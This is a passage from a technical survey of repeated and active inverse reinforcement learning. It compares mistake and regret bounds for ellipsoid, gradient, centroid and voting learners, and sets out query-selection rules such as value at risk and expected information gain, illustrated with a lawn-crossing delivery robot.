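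In this construction, every task offers a choice between staying in the reference state, which is worth nothing, and moving permanently to some state j, which is worth θ*(j) + R(j). The learner has to guess whether θ*(j) is above or below −R(j). Suppose each hidden reward θ*(j) is drawn at random from between −1 and 1. Nature chooses R so that −R(j) is in the middle of the range still possible for θ*(j). The learner has seen nothing that favours either answer, so it guesses wrong half the time. Nature does this for each of the d states in turn, then starts again with ranges about half as wide.

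Each pass through the states produces about d/2 wrong guesses. After roughly log₂(1/ε) passes, the ranges are so narrow that the loss from a wrong guess rarely exceeds ε. Counting only wrong guesses with losses large enough to be mistakes gives at least 25 mistakes on average for d = 50 and ε = 0.1.

The questions are the same as in the halving search, but each unchosen task contains only one of them, so the count again depends on the number of states.

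The gap between 25 and 28,800 comes partly from an extra factor of d in the upper bound. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that later algorithms remove this factor, for example by cutting through the region's centre of mass.

The upper and lower bounds grow without limit as ε approaches zero. A learner with no tolerance could keep making ever smaller errors, because nature can always choose a task whose saving lies between the robot's estimate and θ. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) limits the total loss over any number of rounds but does not claim that the number of suboptimal choices is finite. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that this number is finite under the extra assumption that a single set of weights makes the right choice better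 than every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every task.

### What the person has to judge

The person has to give a yes-or-no verdict on every policy. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person need not say how large the loss is. They add that if the person overlooks a suboptimal policy, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". This is less convincing when the person would have minded had they noticed.

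The verdict is hard to give because the person has to know how much better the learner could have done. The loss compares the learner's policy with the best possible one. One NIPS reviewer asked for a concrete example to support the claim that such supervision is reasonable. Belogolovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may be unable to evaluate a policy this way. They left the ellipsoid method out of their experiments on treating sepsis, partly because it "demands constant expert monitoring".

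The person gives at most 28,800 demonstrations, but the number of verdicts has no such limit. Mistakes can come at any time, so the person has to check every task as carefully as the first.

The proof also requires that the person not correct small losses. If the person corrected every loss, the ellipsoid would still contain θ* after each cut, but the cuts could pass arbitrarily close to it. The ellipsoid would then have no minimum volume, and the limit on the number of mistakes would disappear.

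*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes another setting, in which a person has to demonstrate a correct answer in every round but never tells the learner whether its own answer was right. If the true reward function is one of N candidates, each of which marks every answer as right or wrong, an algorithm from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is fewer than 20 for a million candidates. A simple majority vote among the candidates, by contrast, can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

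### When no mistakes are left

Amin and colleagues prove that once no task could cause the learner to make another mistake, however it breaks ties, its estimate of the reward is within ε of θ* in every entry.

The lawn example shows why. The robot estimates θ at 12 minutes, so it is indifferent when crossing would save exactly 12 minutes. If θ were 14, the robot might still cross in that case, for a net loss of 2 minutes. A robot that cannot make a mistake must therefore have an estimate within one minute of θ, as this one does. The general proof uses the same idea. Setting R = −c makes the learner indifferent between all policies, and the learner then faces a choice that depends only on the entry where c is furthest from θ*.

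The robot cannot detect that it has reached this point. Its evidence still allows θ to be 15, in which case crossing to save 13 minutes would be a mistake. A long run without objections does not rule this out, because deliveries where crossing would save 3 minutes would also produce one. The person can stop supervising only once the learner has identified θ*, and the learner cannot ensure this if nature chooses the tasks.

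The learner's position improves in the intermediate case, where the environment is fixed but it can choose the task rewards, because it can then set R = −c itself. If c is far enough from θ*, and the environment allows enough variety, some policy that looks as good as any other to the learner will have a loss above ε. To compute their score for this variety, which they call the spread, Amin and colleagues write the vectors of K policies as the columns of a matrix X, subtract the average column from each and take the d-th largest singular value of the result. If the spread is positive, a suitable sequence of task rewards, whose length grows only as log(1/ε), brings every entry of the estimate to within

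ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

of the true value.

In the garden, staying on the path, the lawn or the flower bed gives three policies with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their spread is 0.58, and the error is at most 1.7ε. If a fence keeps the robot from spending more than a tenth of its time on the bed, the last vector becomes (0, 0.1), the spread falls to 0.07 and the error limit rises to about 14ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.4, which is useless because each reward is already known to lie between −1 and 1. A smaller ε would fix this and require relatively few extra tasks, but the person would have to notice much smaller losses.

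K can be very large, but the result also holds for any selection of policies, so a small, varied selection gives a better limit. More seriously, the theorem assumes the learner breaks ties unluckily. When every policy looks equally good, a learner that happens to pick the right one gets no demonstration and learns nothing from the task.

### Demonstrating a single route

An occupancy vector averages over every trajectory a policy might produce, but a person can usually show only one at a time. Amin and colleagues therefore give a version of the algorithm for single trajectories. The total reward of one trajectory depends partly on luck, so the person cannot use it to judge the policy. The person checks each action and counts an error if the expected value of taking action a in state s, then acting optimally, is more than ε below that of acting optimally from s onwards.

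A NIPS reviewer pointed out that this changes what counts as a mistake. The original loss averages over the task's starting states, so an error in a state the learner almost never reaches has little effect on it, whereas the trajectory version counts that error in full whenever it occurs.

The person then has to demonstrate from the state where the learner went wrong. Suppose that on wet days the robot sometimes slides from the gate to the edge of the flower bed, close to the porch, and then drives over the flowers. If the person demonstrated from the gate, they might not slide, and they would never show what to do beside the bed. Their route might even score worse than the robot's, despite the damaged flowers, because the slide shortened the robot's route. A learner that compared the two routes could then draw the wrong conclusion. If the person starts beside the bed instead, both routes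 are compared from the same state, and an error in the action implies that the policy loses more than ε from there. The original proof then applies, because it already allowed any starting state.

One demonstrated route is a noisy sample of the person's occupancy, so the learner collects demonstrations from n mistakes, averages them and makes a single cut. Each demonstration lasts log(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, or 48 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, because discounting makes later steps negligible. With high probability, the total number of mistakes is at most of order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

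The constants are large. The published formula for n has 32 in the denominator, but the inequality in the proof requires about 288 · log(2/δ′)/ε² demonstrations in each batch, where δ′ is the acceptable chance of a bad cut. With 50 states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure overall, each batch needs about 400,000 demonstrations, and the limit on mistakes is about 14 billion. The corresponding formula in Belogolovsky and colleagues also has a large constant, 512, in the numerator.

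The ellipsoid method also loses its main theoretical advantage when the expert can supply only single sampled routes instead of exact averages. Belogolovsky and colleagues compare it with methods that adjust the estimate in small steps. The number of demonstrations the ellipsoid method needs grows only as log(1/ε) with exact averages, compared with 1/ε² for the others, but it grows as 1/ε² for all of them with sampled routes.

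## How small can the total cost of mistakes be made?

A learner can keep its total loss below a fixed limit over any number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses them. In 2021 the best known limit grew faster than exponentially in d, the number of unknowns. By October 2026 it was down to a multiple of √d, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor. These results are for online inverse linear optimization, also called contextual recommendation, a problem closely related to repeated IRL.

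*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who learns from a senior physician. Each patient could have any of several treatments, and a list of d numbers describes each treatment's effectiveness, side effects, cost and so on. The resident recommends a treatment x̂ and then sees the physician's choice, x. The physician picks the treatment with the highest score w* · x, where w* is a fixed list of weights that the resident never sees. The resident's regret is the sum of w* · (x − x̂) over all patients, which is how far the recommendations fell short by the physician's standards.

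Repeated IRL has the same structure, with policies as the options, occupancy vectors as their descriptions and the hidden reward as w*, but the feedback differs. In repeated IRL, the person demonstrates only after a mistake, so the learner can infer from silence that its loss was at most ε. Here the learner sees the person's choice every time but cannot tell whether its recommendation was nearly as good or much worse. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) note this difference from the work of Amin and colleagues. The goal also differs, because regret includes losses too small to count as mistakes.

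On the lawn, the robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 16 minutes and acts on the midpoint of its range. It errs only when the minutes saved, m, fall between its estimate and θ, so each error loses less than half the width of the range. The person's choice then rules out at least half of the range. The first error therefore loses less than 8 minutes, the second less than 4, the third less than 2, and so on, so the robot's regret stays below 16 minutes over any number of deliveries.

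This argument fails with several unknowns, because a cut that removes half of the possible weights can leave the remaining region just as long in the direction that matters for the next task. From here on, w* and the options have length at most 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Limits that grow with the number of tasks

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* explains, they treated each of the person's choices as a gradient, a direction in which to improve the estimate. In its simplest form, the learner recommends the best option under its current estimate ŵ and then takes a small step:

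new ŵ = ŵ + η(x − x̂).

The step changes the squared distance between ŵ and w* by

−2η(w* − ŵ) · (x − x̂) + η²|x − x̂|².

The first term is an improvement of at least 2η times the loss, because x̂ looked at least as good as x under ŵ. The second term, the increase from overshooting, is at most 4η². If ŵ starts at zero, the squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so the regret after T rounds is at most 1/(2η) + 2ηT. With η = 1/(2√T), this bound equals 2√T. After a million rounds, it is 2,000, or 0.002 per round. The average loss goes to zero as T grows, even though the bound on the total keeps increasing.

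The gradient method does not use the fact that a choice rules out every w under which another option would have been better. Besbes and colleagues studied a learner that tracks all the weights still possible and acts on their circumcentre, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any remaining candidate. They proved that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee for a single decision. But using it repeatedly can make regret grow in proportion to T.

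A two-dimensional example shows why. The smallest circle around a half-disc has its centre in the middle of the straight edge, so the learner's estimate lies on the boundary of the set of possible weights. Nature can offer two options that look almost equally good under this estimate, where the line separating weights that favour one option from weights that favour the other runs along the straight edge. The learner picks the wrong option and loses substantially, since the true weights may lie deep inside the half-disc. The person's choice then rules out only a sliver next to the edge. Nature can repeat this with slight variations, causing regret each time while revealing almost nothing.

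Besbes and colleagues avoid this by replacing the set of possible weights with an ellipsoidal cone that contains it. The centre of the cone is well inside it, so any choice with high regret also removes a useful part of the cone. They call this "inverse exploration", because the learner gains information without choosing any of the tasks. The learner also skips the update when its decision was nearly optimal, which prevents the cone from becoming too thin. Its regret is O(d⁴ log T). In simulations of shoppers choosing products within a budget, it did better than two of the earlier learners in every case they tried.

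Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to O(d log T) in 2021 by acting on the centroid, or centre of mass, of a slightly enlarged region. A plane through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so each cut removes at least that much. If the enlargement is of order 1/T, only about d log T rounds can have a loss above 1/T, and the losses in the remaining rounds add up to at most 1. In the same paper, they gave the first limit that does not depend on T, exp(O(d log d)), by using an ellipsoid instead of the centroid. For 50 unknowns, that is about 10⁸⁵, even without the hidden constants.

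The centroid method also slows down as the choices pile up. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* estimates that a round takes at least about d⁵T³ operations. That paper achieves the same O(d log T) regret with an online Newton step, which is a gradient step that also takes account of which directions the learner has already explored. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, gives a particularly short version:

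ŵ = A⁻¹ Σ(x − x̂), with A = λI + Σ(x − x̂)(x − x̂)ᵀ.

The sums run over all earlier rounds, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. A grows in directions where the person has often disagreed with the learner, so multiplying by A⁻¹ shortens later steps in those directions. Updating A⁻¹ takes about d² operations, however many rounds have passed.

### The cutting-plane game

To remove log T altogether, Cai and colleagues worked with a simpler problem that Gollapudi and colleagues had isolated. A point w* is hidden somewhere within distance ρ of the origin. In each round, the learner names a point p, and an adversary replies with a direction v, a vector of length 1, such that

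r = (w* − p) · v ≥ 0.

The learner can infer from the reply that w* is at least as far along v as p is. The learner's loss is r, the difference between their positions along v, but the learner never finds out how large r is.

Any good strategy for this game gives a good recommender. The learner uses p as its estimate of the person's weights and recommends the best option under p. Let δ = x − x̂ be the difference between the person's choice and the recommendation. The recommendation is best under p and the person's choice is best under w*, so p · δ ≤ 0 ≤ w* · δ. Therefore v = δ/|δ| is a legal reply, and

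loss = w* · δ ≤ (w* − p) · δ = |δ| · r ≤ 2r.

The regret is at most twice the total the learner pays in the game.

Cai and colleagues' strategy keeps a matrix H, which starts as the identity and records how much the learner has explored each direction. After each reply it computes s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), which is small if the learner has already explored v, and then makes two updates:

new H = H + (τ/s) vvᵀ,

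new p = p + α(new H)⁻¹v,

where τ and α are small constants. The important change from the Newton step is the division by s. The regret bound contains the sum of all the values of s². With one unknown and no division by s, H grows steadily, s² falls as 1/t, and its sum over T rounds grows as log T. With the division, H grows as t², s² falls as 1/t², and the sum stays finite. The total the learner pays in the game is then at most 6√3 · dρ, or about 10.4dρ, for any number of rounds. An AI system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found this result from an initial prompt, and the authors then checked the proof.

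A month earlier, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) had reached O(d) by a different method, a weighted vote over a fine grid of candidate reward weights. Each candidate votes for every option that is nearly optimal under its reward weights, and the learner recommends the option with the largest weighted vote. After the person chooses, the learner removes the candidates that did not vote for the person's choice, and doubles the voting weight of those that voted for that choice but not for the recommendation. The total voting weight never rises, because the recommendation had at least as large a vote as the person's choice. The candidate closest to w* always survives, and its voting weight doubles whenever the learner's loss is large. With N candidates, there can therefore be at most log₂ N large losses.

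A single grid still gives a limit that grows as d log T. Dewasurendra combines grids of every fineness in one vote, which removes the dependence on T. But the number of tests per round then grows as T to a power proportional to d, and the learner produces no estimate of w*. Cai and colleagues' learner always has one and needs only about d² operations per round, plus one search for the best option.

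### Unlearning

In September 2026, Sakaue lowered the limit on regret from O(d) to O(√d). The learner compares the available options in pairs and picks one at random, with probabilities chosen so that, by its current scores, no option beats the random pick on average. This settled how regret depends on d, but only in theory. The proved limit on expected regret is 2²¹√d, or about 15 million for 50 unknowns. Each round adds at most 2 to the regret, so the limit is uninformative for the first seven million rounds. Sakaue also proved that each round's computation ends, but not that it ends within a reasonable time.

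*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems a month later. Its learner makes no random choices, runs in polynomial time and has regret of at most 12.75√d for d unknowns, or about 90 when d is 50. An AI system based on Gemini 4 found the proof, and the authors report a version verified in the proof checker Lean.

The method is a variation on Cai and colleagues' strategy. In that strategy, every reply permanently shortens later steps in the same direction, so each reply has to have a small effect or the learner will stall. Gupta and colleagues let each reply have a much larger effect but cancel it once the learner has moved on. The matrix is

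H = I + Σ γᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the sum includes only the terms that are still active. One round works as follows, with α = ρ/(3√d).

1. The learner names p and receives v.
2. It moves p in the direction H⁻¹v for a time α.
3. Each active term has a slab around the point where the learner added it. If p reaches the edge of a slab on the way, the learner removes that term from H and continues in the new direction H⁻¹v.
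4. At the end of the move, the learner computes s² = vᵀH⁻¹v and adds a new term for v with γ = 1/(8s²). The new slab contains the points within 4αs² of the current p, measured along v.

Suppose there are d = 50 unknowns, w* is at the maximum distance ρ, and every reply points straight at it. If the learner never removed any terms, each step would be 8/9 as long as the one before. The steps would together cover at most 9α = 3ρ/√d, or 42% of the distance. The learner would therefore stay at least 0.58ρ from w* and incur a loss of at least that much in every round. Removing terms keeps the steps from continually shrinking in a direction that replies keep confirming.

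The proof tracks the squared distance from p to w*, measured with H as (p − w*)ᵀH(p − w*). Moving p reduces this distance by an amount that grows with r. Adding a term increases it by γ times the square of the remaining gap along v, which is too much when r is large. Removing the term later reduces the distance by a similar amount. The difference between these two amounts contains no r², and the width of the slab keeps the part proportional to r below αr. Once the learner has removed a term, the net effect of that term's round is therefore to reduce the squared distance by at least αr.

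This leaves the terms that the learner never removes, each of which can add up to (9/8)α²s². To limit their total, Gupta and colleagues build a matrix from these terms alone and follow the trace of its inverse, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d, never becomes negative and falls by at least s²/9 with each term, so the values of s² add up to at most 9d. Combining everything gives

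α · (total paid) ≤ ρ² + (81/8)dα² = (17/8)ρ²,

so the total paid is at most (51/8)ρ√d. With ρ = 1, doubling this gives the regret bound of 12.75√d.

No learner can do much better. Suppose each of the d weights is 1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign decided by a coin toss. In round i, the learner chooses between two options that differ only in the sign of their i-th entry, +1 or −1. The earlier rounds give no information about the i-th weight, so the learner picks the wrong option half the time and loses 2/√d when it does. Its expected loss is 1/√d in each of the first d rounds, or √d in total. For 50 weights that is about 7, compared with the upper limit of 90.

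*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* and Dewasurendra both prove lower bounds of order d. These are consistent with an upper bound of order √d because the results differ only in the scale of w*. Dewasurendra's difficult case has weights of 1 and −1, so w* has length √d instead of 1.

### From regret back to mistakes

These bounds can also limit the number of mistakes in repeated IRL. The argument below is derived from the published results but is not stated as a theorem in any of these papers.

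The known task reward R cancels, as in the ellipsoid proof, so the loss is at most (θ* − p) · δ and each mistake is a valid round of the cutting-plane game. In rounds without a mistake, the person shows nothing and the learner does not change p, so those rounds are not part of the game. The bound on the total loss holds for any sequence of replies, including one that contains only mistakes.

Amin and colleagues let each entry of θ* lie between −1 and 1, so θ* can be as long as √d. Putting ρ = √d into Gupta and colleagues' bound gives a total loss of at most 12.75d. Each mistake adds more than ε to the loss, so there are fewer than 12.75d/ε mistakes. For d = 50 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 6,400, compared with about 28,800 from the ellipsoid bound. Occupancy vectors are never more than √2 apart, and using √2 instead of 2 lowers the limit to about 4,500.

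Plain gradient steps also have a lower mistake bound than the ellipsoid method in this example. With η = ε/2, every mistake reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least ε · ε − (ε²/4) · 2 = ε²/2. The squared distance starts at no more than d, so there are at most 2d/ε² = 10,000 mistakes. Small steps also did better in the motorway experiment of Belogolovsky and colleagues.

The centroid does far better. Suppose the learner acts on the centroid of the rewards still possible and, after each mistake, cuts the region through that point. Each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63%. As with the ellipsoid, no cut ever removes a reward that lies in the starting box and within ε/2 of θ* in every entry. These rewards fill a volume of at least (ε/2)ᵈ, even if θ* is in a corner, and the starting box has volume 2ᵈ. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

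d · ln(4/ε) / 0.459,

or about 400. Gollapudi and colleagues had to enlarge their region by an amount tied to T because their learner might cut after a tiny loss. In repeated IRL the person's tolerance makes this unnecessary, so ε takes the place of 1/T.

A vote with a single grid does slightly better still. If the grid is fine enough that one candidate is within ε/4 of θ* in every entry, it needs about (4/ε)ᵈ candidates, and the vote makes at most d · log₂(4/ε) mistakes, or 266.

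| Learner | Limit on mistakes | With d = 50, ε = 0.1 | With d = 50, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε) | 28,800 | 40,500 |
| Gradient steps | 2d/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removable terms | 12.75d/ε | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| Centroid | 2.18d · ln(4/ε) | 400 | 650 |
| Vote | d · log₂(4/ε) | 266 | 432 |

The upper limits on mistakes for the centroid and the vote grow as d log(1/ε). This matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound that Amin and colleagues proved for any learner, and so closes the gap they left open. The learner with the best regret bound need not have the best mistake bound, because a total loss of 12.75d could consist of thousands of losses just above ε. When ε is 0.01, even the ellipsoid has a smaller upper limit on mistakes than that learner.

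The centroid and the vote are both hard to compute. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* estimates that finding the centroid after 400 cuts with 50 unknowns would take around 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and that the vote would need about 10⁸⁰ candidates. A version of Gupta and colleagues' learner needs only about d² log T operations per round on average.

The two settings also differ in what the person has to do. A limit on regret does not limit the number of choices the person makes, since the learner has to see one in every round. This adds no work if the person would have chosen anyway, as a shopper would, but a physician who has to review every patient has just as much to do after the resident improves.

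### When the person chooses badly

As Cai and colleagues point out, the reduction to the cutting-plane game needs only w* · δ ≥ 0. This means that the person's choice must be at least as good as the learner's recommendation by the person's own standards, but need not be the best option. Coactive learning builds on a similar idea. Under this weaker assumption, the guarantees limit how far the learner falls short of the person's choice, which may be worse than the best available.

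The problem is harder when the person sometimes chooses something worse than the recommendation. No learner can guarantee good results compared with the best option, because a person who always picks the same neutral option reveals nothing about w*. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* therefore compares the learner with the person's actual choices. If D is the total amount the person loses by choosing badly, the learner's regret relative to those choices is O(d log T + √(D · d log T)). In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removed the dependence on T, giving a bound of O(√d + d^(1/4)√D). Its algorithm runs several learners, each suited to a different level of error and based on Gupta and colleagues' removable terms, and mixes their estimates, so it doesn't need D in advance.

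If the person loses an average of 0.01 per round, D is T/100 and the learner's regret relative to the person grows only as √T. The average difference between them per round therefore goes to zero, so the learner becomes about as good as the person, but it isn't guaranteed to become better.

Other results allow for corrupted replies, which point the wrong way by a total amount C. The total loss of Cai and colleagues' learner in the game is then at most 14dρ + 6C, but the learner must be given an upper limit on C beforehand. They explain that it needs this because the sum of s² is finite, so p can move only a limited total distance. An adversary could use false replies to push p too far away to return, then answer honestly forever while the losses grew. Gupta and colleagues report a limit of O(ρ√d + C) for a learner that needs no information about C. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds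 in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) gives a limit of O((C + 1)d log d), also without information about C, when the sets of options are M-convex. This condition holds, for example, when the person must pick exactly k items from a list. Their method detects corrupted choices from inconsistencies among the observed choices.

Random errors are closer to how people behave. Sakaue's November paper covers them in contextual search, where the learner predicts a number and the person says whether it is too high or too low. The lawn robot might guess that the tracks are as bad as a 12-minute delay, and the person would say whether they are worse or less bad. If every reply is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, the expected total error of the predictions is of order √d/κ² over any number of rounds, and no learner can do better in general. Replies that are correct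 three times out of four give κ = 0.5, so the limit is four times as high as for a person who never errs. But the guarantee requires the probability to stay above one half by a fixed amount even when the guess is almost right. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability falls to one half as the guess approaches the true value, so the guarantee does not apply.

A learner can satisfy all of these limits on regret and still make ever smaller errors forever. The number of errors can be bounded only if there is a smallest possible error. Kitaoka assumes a fixed margin, here called γ, which limits the number of wrong choices to at most a multiple of 1/γ², much like the 2d/ε² for gradient steps. Kitaoka also reports that Oki and Sakaue's M-convex learner makes at most O(d log d) suboptimal choices. In the lawn example, it is enough that the savings are whole minutes. With θ = 11.5, the robot can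 choose wrongly only if its estimate is off by more than half a minute, and halving a 16-minute range brings the estimate within half a minute after at most four errors.

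## How does a learner choose where to ask for a demonstration?

A learner that cannot design tasks freely may still be able to choose where the person gives the next demonstration. It might ask what the person would do in one state, ask for a whole route from a chosen starting point, or move the person to a different environment. Active IRL covers all three. The learner usually starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates them after every demonstration. It then scores each possible query and chooses the highest-scoring one. The methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

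With one unknown, most of the scores lead to the same question. If the lawn robot thinks every θ from 0 to 16 is equally likely, it asks about a delivery on which crossing would save 8 minutes, as in the halving search. The scores lead to different questions when there are several unknowns, when some mistakes are worse than others, or when the person's choices are partly random.

### Asking about a single state

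Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first active IRL algorithm. Their learner asks about the state where it is least sure how the person behaves. Under the Boltzmann model, each candidate reward implies a probability for every action. The learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. For each action, it computes the probability μ(k) that the person's action probability lies in interval k. Its uncertainty about the action is the entropy

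H = −Σ μ(k) log μ(k), summed over all intervals k.

The entropy is zero if one interval holds all the probability and highest if every interval is equally likely. The learner averages the entropy over the actions available in each state and queries the state with the highest average.

Lopes and colleagues tried this on a row of 21 states, numbered from −1 to 1, with a reward that peaked at 0.15. At first, the learner had seen only that the person moved inwards from the three states at each end. It then asked for demonstrations at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is roughly a binary search for the peak. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) later developed a binary-search version with a proven limit on the number of queries.

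How much the learner gains by choosing where to ask depends on how the rewards of different states are related. In a 15 × 15 grid where the only unknown was the position of the goal, Lopes and colleagues' learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked at random. In a 10 × 10 grid where each square could have any reward, it had no apparent advantage. Such rewards can produce any policy, so the learner can infer little about other squares from an answer about one.

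Entropy also doesn't measure how bad a wrong action would be. Suppose the garden has a strip of gravel, where wheel marks are as bad as a delay of between 0 and 1 minute, and the person never makes mistakes. The robot is as unsure about crossing the gravel to save half a minute as about crossing the lawn to save 8, so the two queries have the same entropy. But a wrong choice about the gravel is at most as bad as a half-minute delay.

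Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by how much the learner's current policy π might lose from there. If the true reward were R, the loss would be

loss(s, R) = V*(s) − V^π(s),

where V* is the value of the best policy under R and V^π is the value of the learner's policy. The learner draws many candidate rewards from its current beliefs, calculates the loss under each and sorts the results. The 95th percentile is the state's value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance, and the learner queries the state where it is highest. If the robot acts on the midpoint of each range, its value at risk is 7.2 minutes for the lawn query and 0.45 minutes for the gravel query, so it asks about the lawn.

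With this score, the learner also avoids questions whose answers could not improve the policy. In an example from Brown and colleagues, every route from the rightmost squares of a grid passes through a blue square. The entropy learner asked about two of these squares in a row. The value-at-risk learner asked about one and then about a yellow square elsewhere, because the robot could not avoid the blue square whatever its reward.

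The learner can also use value at risk to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations, for example once no state has a value at risk above 5% of the best achievable value. A learner that waits for objections, as in repeated IRL, has no such test. But the test's reliability depends on how accurate the prior and the choice model are.

In one simulated grid, random querying took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The advantage was much smaller in grids where almost any query was informative. Brown and colleagues also used simulated demonstrations to teach a robot to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The learner generated 50 random arrangements of the table and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. It placed the objects more accurately than a learner that asked about random arrangements.

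*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to each of these rules. The one for entropy has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the learner already knows which to take. In the second, each action is worth 2 or 3, so the learner doesn't know which is better. With β = 2, the entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the learner asks for a demonstration in the first state, where it is less useful.

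These figures depend on treating action probabilities of 99.97% and 99.999% as different, which Lopes and colleagues' method would do only with about 3,000 intervals. The objection still holds for less extreme values. The person would choose the first action 73% of the time if it were worth 1.5 and 95% of the time if it were worth 2.5, and ten intervals are enough to distinguish those probabilities.

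The counterexample to value at risk has two rooms. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second room, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either room. With γ = 0.9, it could lose 22 points starting from the first room and 20 starting from the second, so it asks about the first. But most of the possible loss from the first room comes from the choice in the second. If the learner is equally likely to start in either room, asking about the first reduces its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1.

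### Asking for a whole route

People often find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to say what they would do in a series of unrelated snapshots. The learner can therefore choose a starting point and let the person drive from there, since a single route can show what they would do in many states.

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a learner that predicts the person's route from each starting point, adds up how unpredictable the person's actions are along the way, and asks for a demonstration where the total is highest. This rule can fail completely when several actions are equally good. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there has the same result, so a Boltzmann person picks at random. The learner cannot predict these actions, so it keeps asking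 for demonstrations from the jail and never learns anything.

A better score separates uncertainty about the reward from the person's own randomness. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing queries by expected information gain, and the PAC paper develops two versions of this. The version for learning the reward scores a starting point s₀ by

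I(τ; r) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)],

where τ is the route the person might take. The first probability assumes a particular reward r, and the second averages over all the rewards that the learner considers possible. E is the average over those rewards and the routes they would produce. The score is high when the candidate rewards predict different routes.

On the lawn with β = 1, the person's choice at 8 minutes has 1 bit of uncertainty. About 0.3 bits come from the person's randomness, so the robot expects to learn 0.7 bits about θ. A choice between two identical paths round the lawn also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it comes from the person's randomness, so the expected gain is zero. The expected gain in the jail is zero for the same reason.

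A learner can know what to do without knowing the exact reward. A robot that already knows to avoid lava doesn't need to know whether the reward for entering it is −50 or −100. The second version, PAC-EIG, therefore measures information about whether the learner's actions are good enough. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy loses no more than ε.

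For each state, PAC-EIG compares the learner's action with every alternative, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The learner's action is "correct" if it is at least as good as the alternative, "approximately correct" if it is worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. A policy that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step loses less than ε overall, because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). PAC-EIG scores a starting point by how much information a route from there is expected to give about these labels.

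The guarantee follows from the fact that the learner's uncertainty about the labels is finite. As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, some state has a probability of at least δ/S that the learner's action there is not correct, where S is the number of states. The learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so with A actions that action also has a probability of at least 1/A of being optimal. The person would behave differently in these two cases, so a demonstration from that state must provide some minimum amount of information. The expected number of demonstrations is therefore at most

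4 · ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

This was the first guarantee for active IRL with a person who makes mistakes, but its limit on the number of demonstrations is far too high to be useful. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion.

One variant of PAC-EIG gives more weight to states the learner's policy visits often. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with β = 4, a learner using it met the standard ε = δ = 0.1 after only 50 single-state queries. The task always began in one of two squares, so most of the grid hardly mattered. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as value at risk and the reward-learning score. In an 8 × 8 grid where the task could begin anywhere, both kinds of information gain roughly matched value at risk and beat the other older rules. In the grid with the jail, both kinds found an optimal policy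 within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

All of these scores require the learner to track its beliefs, which can take a lot of computation. In a grid of 100 squares, Lopes and colleagues' full method sampled about 12,000 rewards and had to solve a planning problem for each. They reduced this to about 70 planning problems by considering only rewards close to the most probable one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids repeated planning by learning a distribution over Q-values, from which the learner can calculate rewards in one step. The method performed well with both fixed demonstrations and active learning in several tasks, including Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

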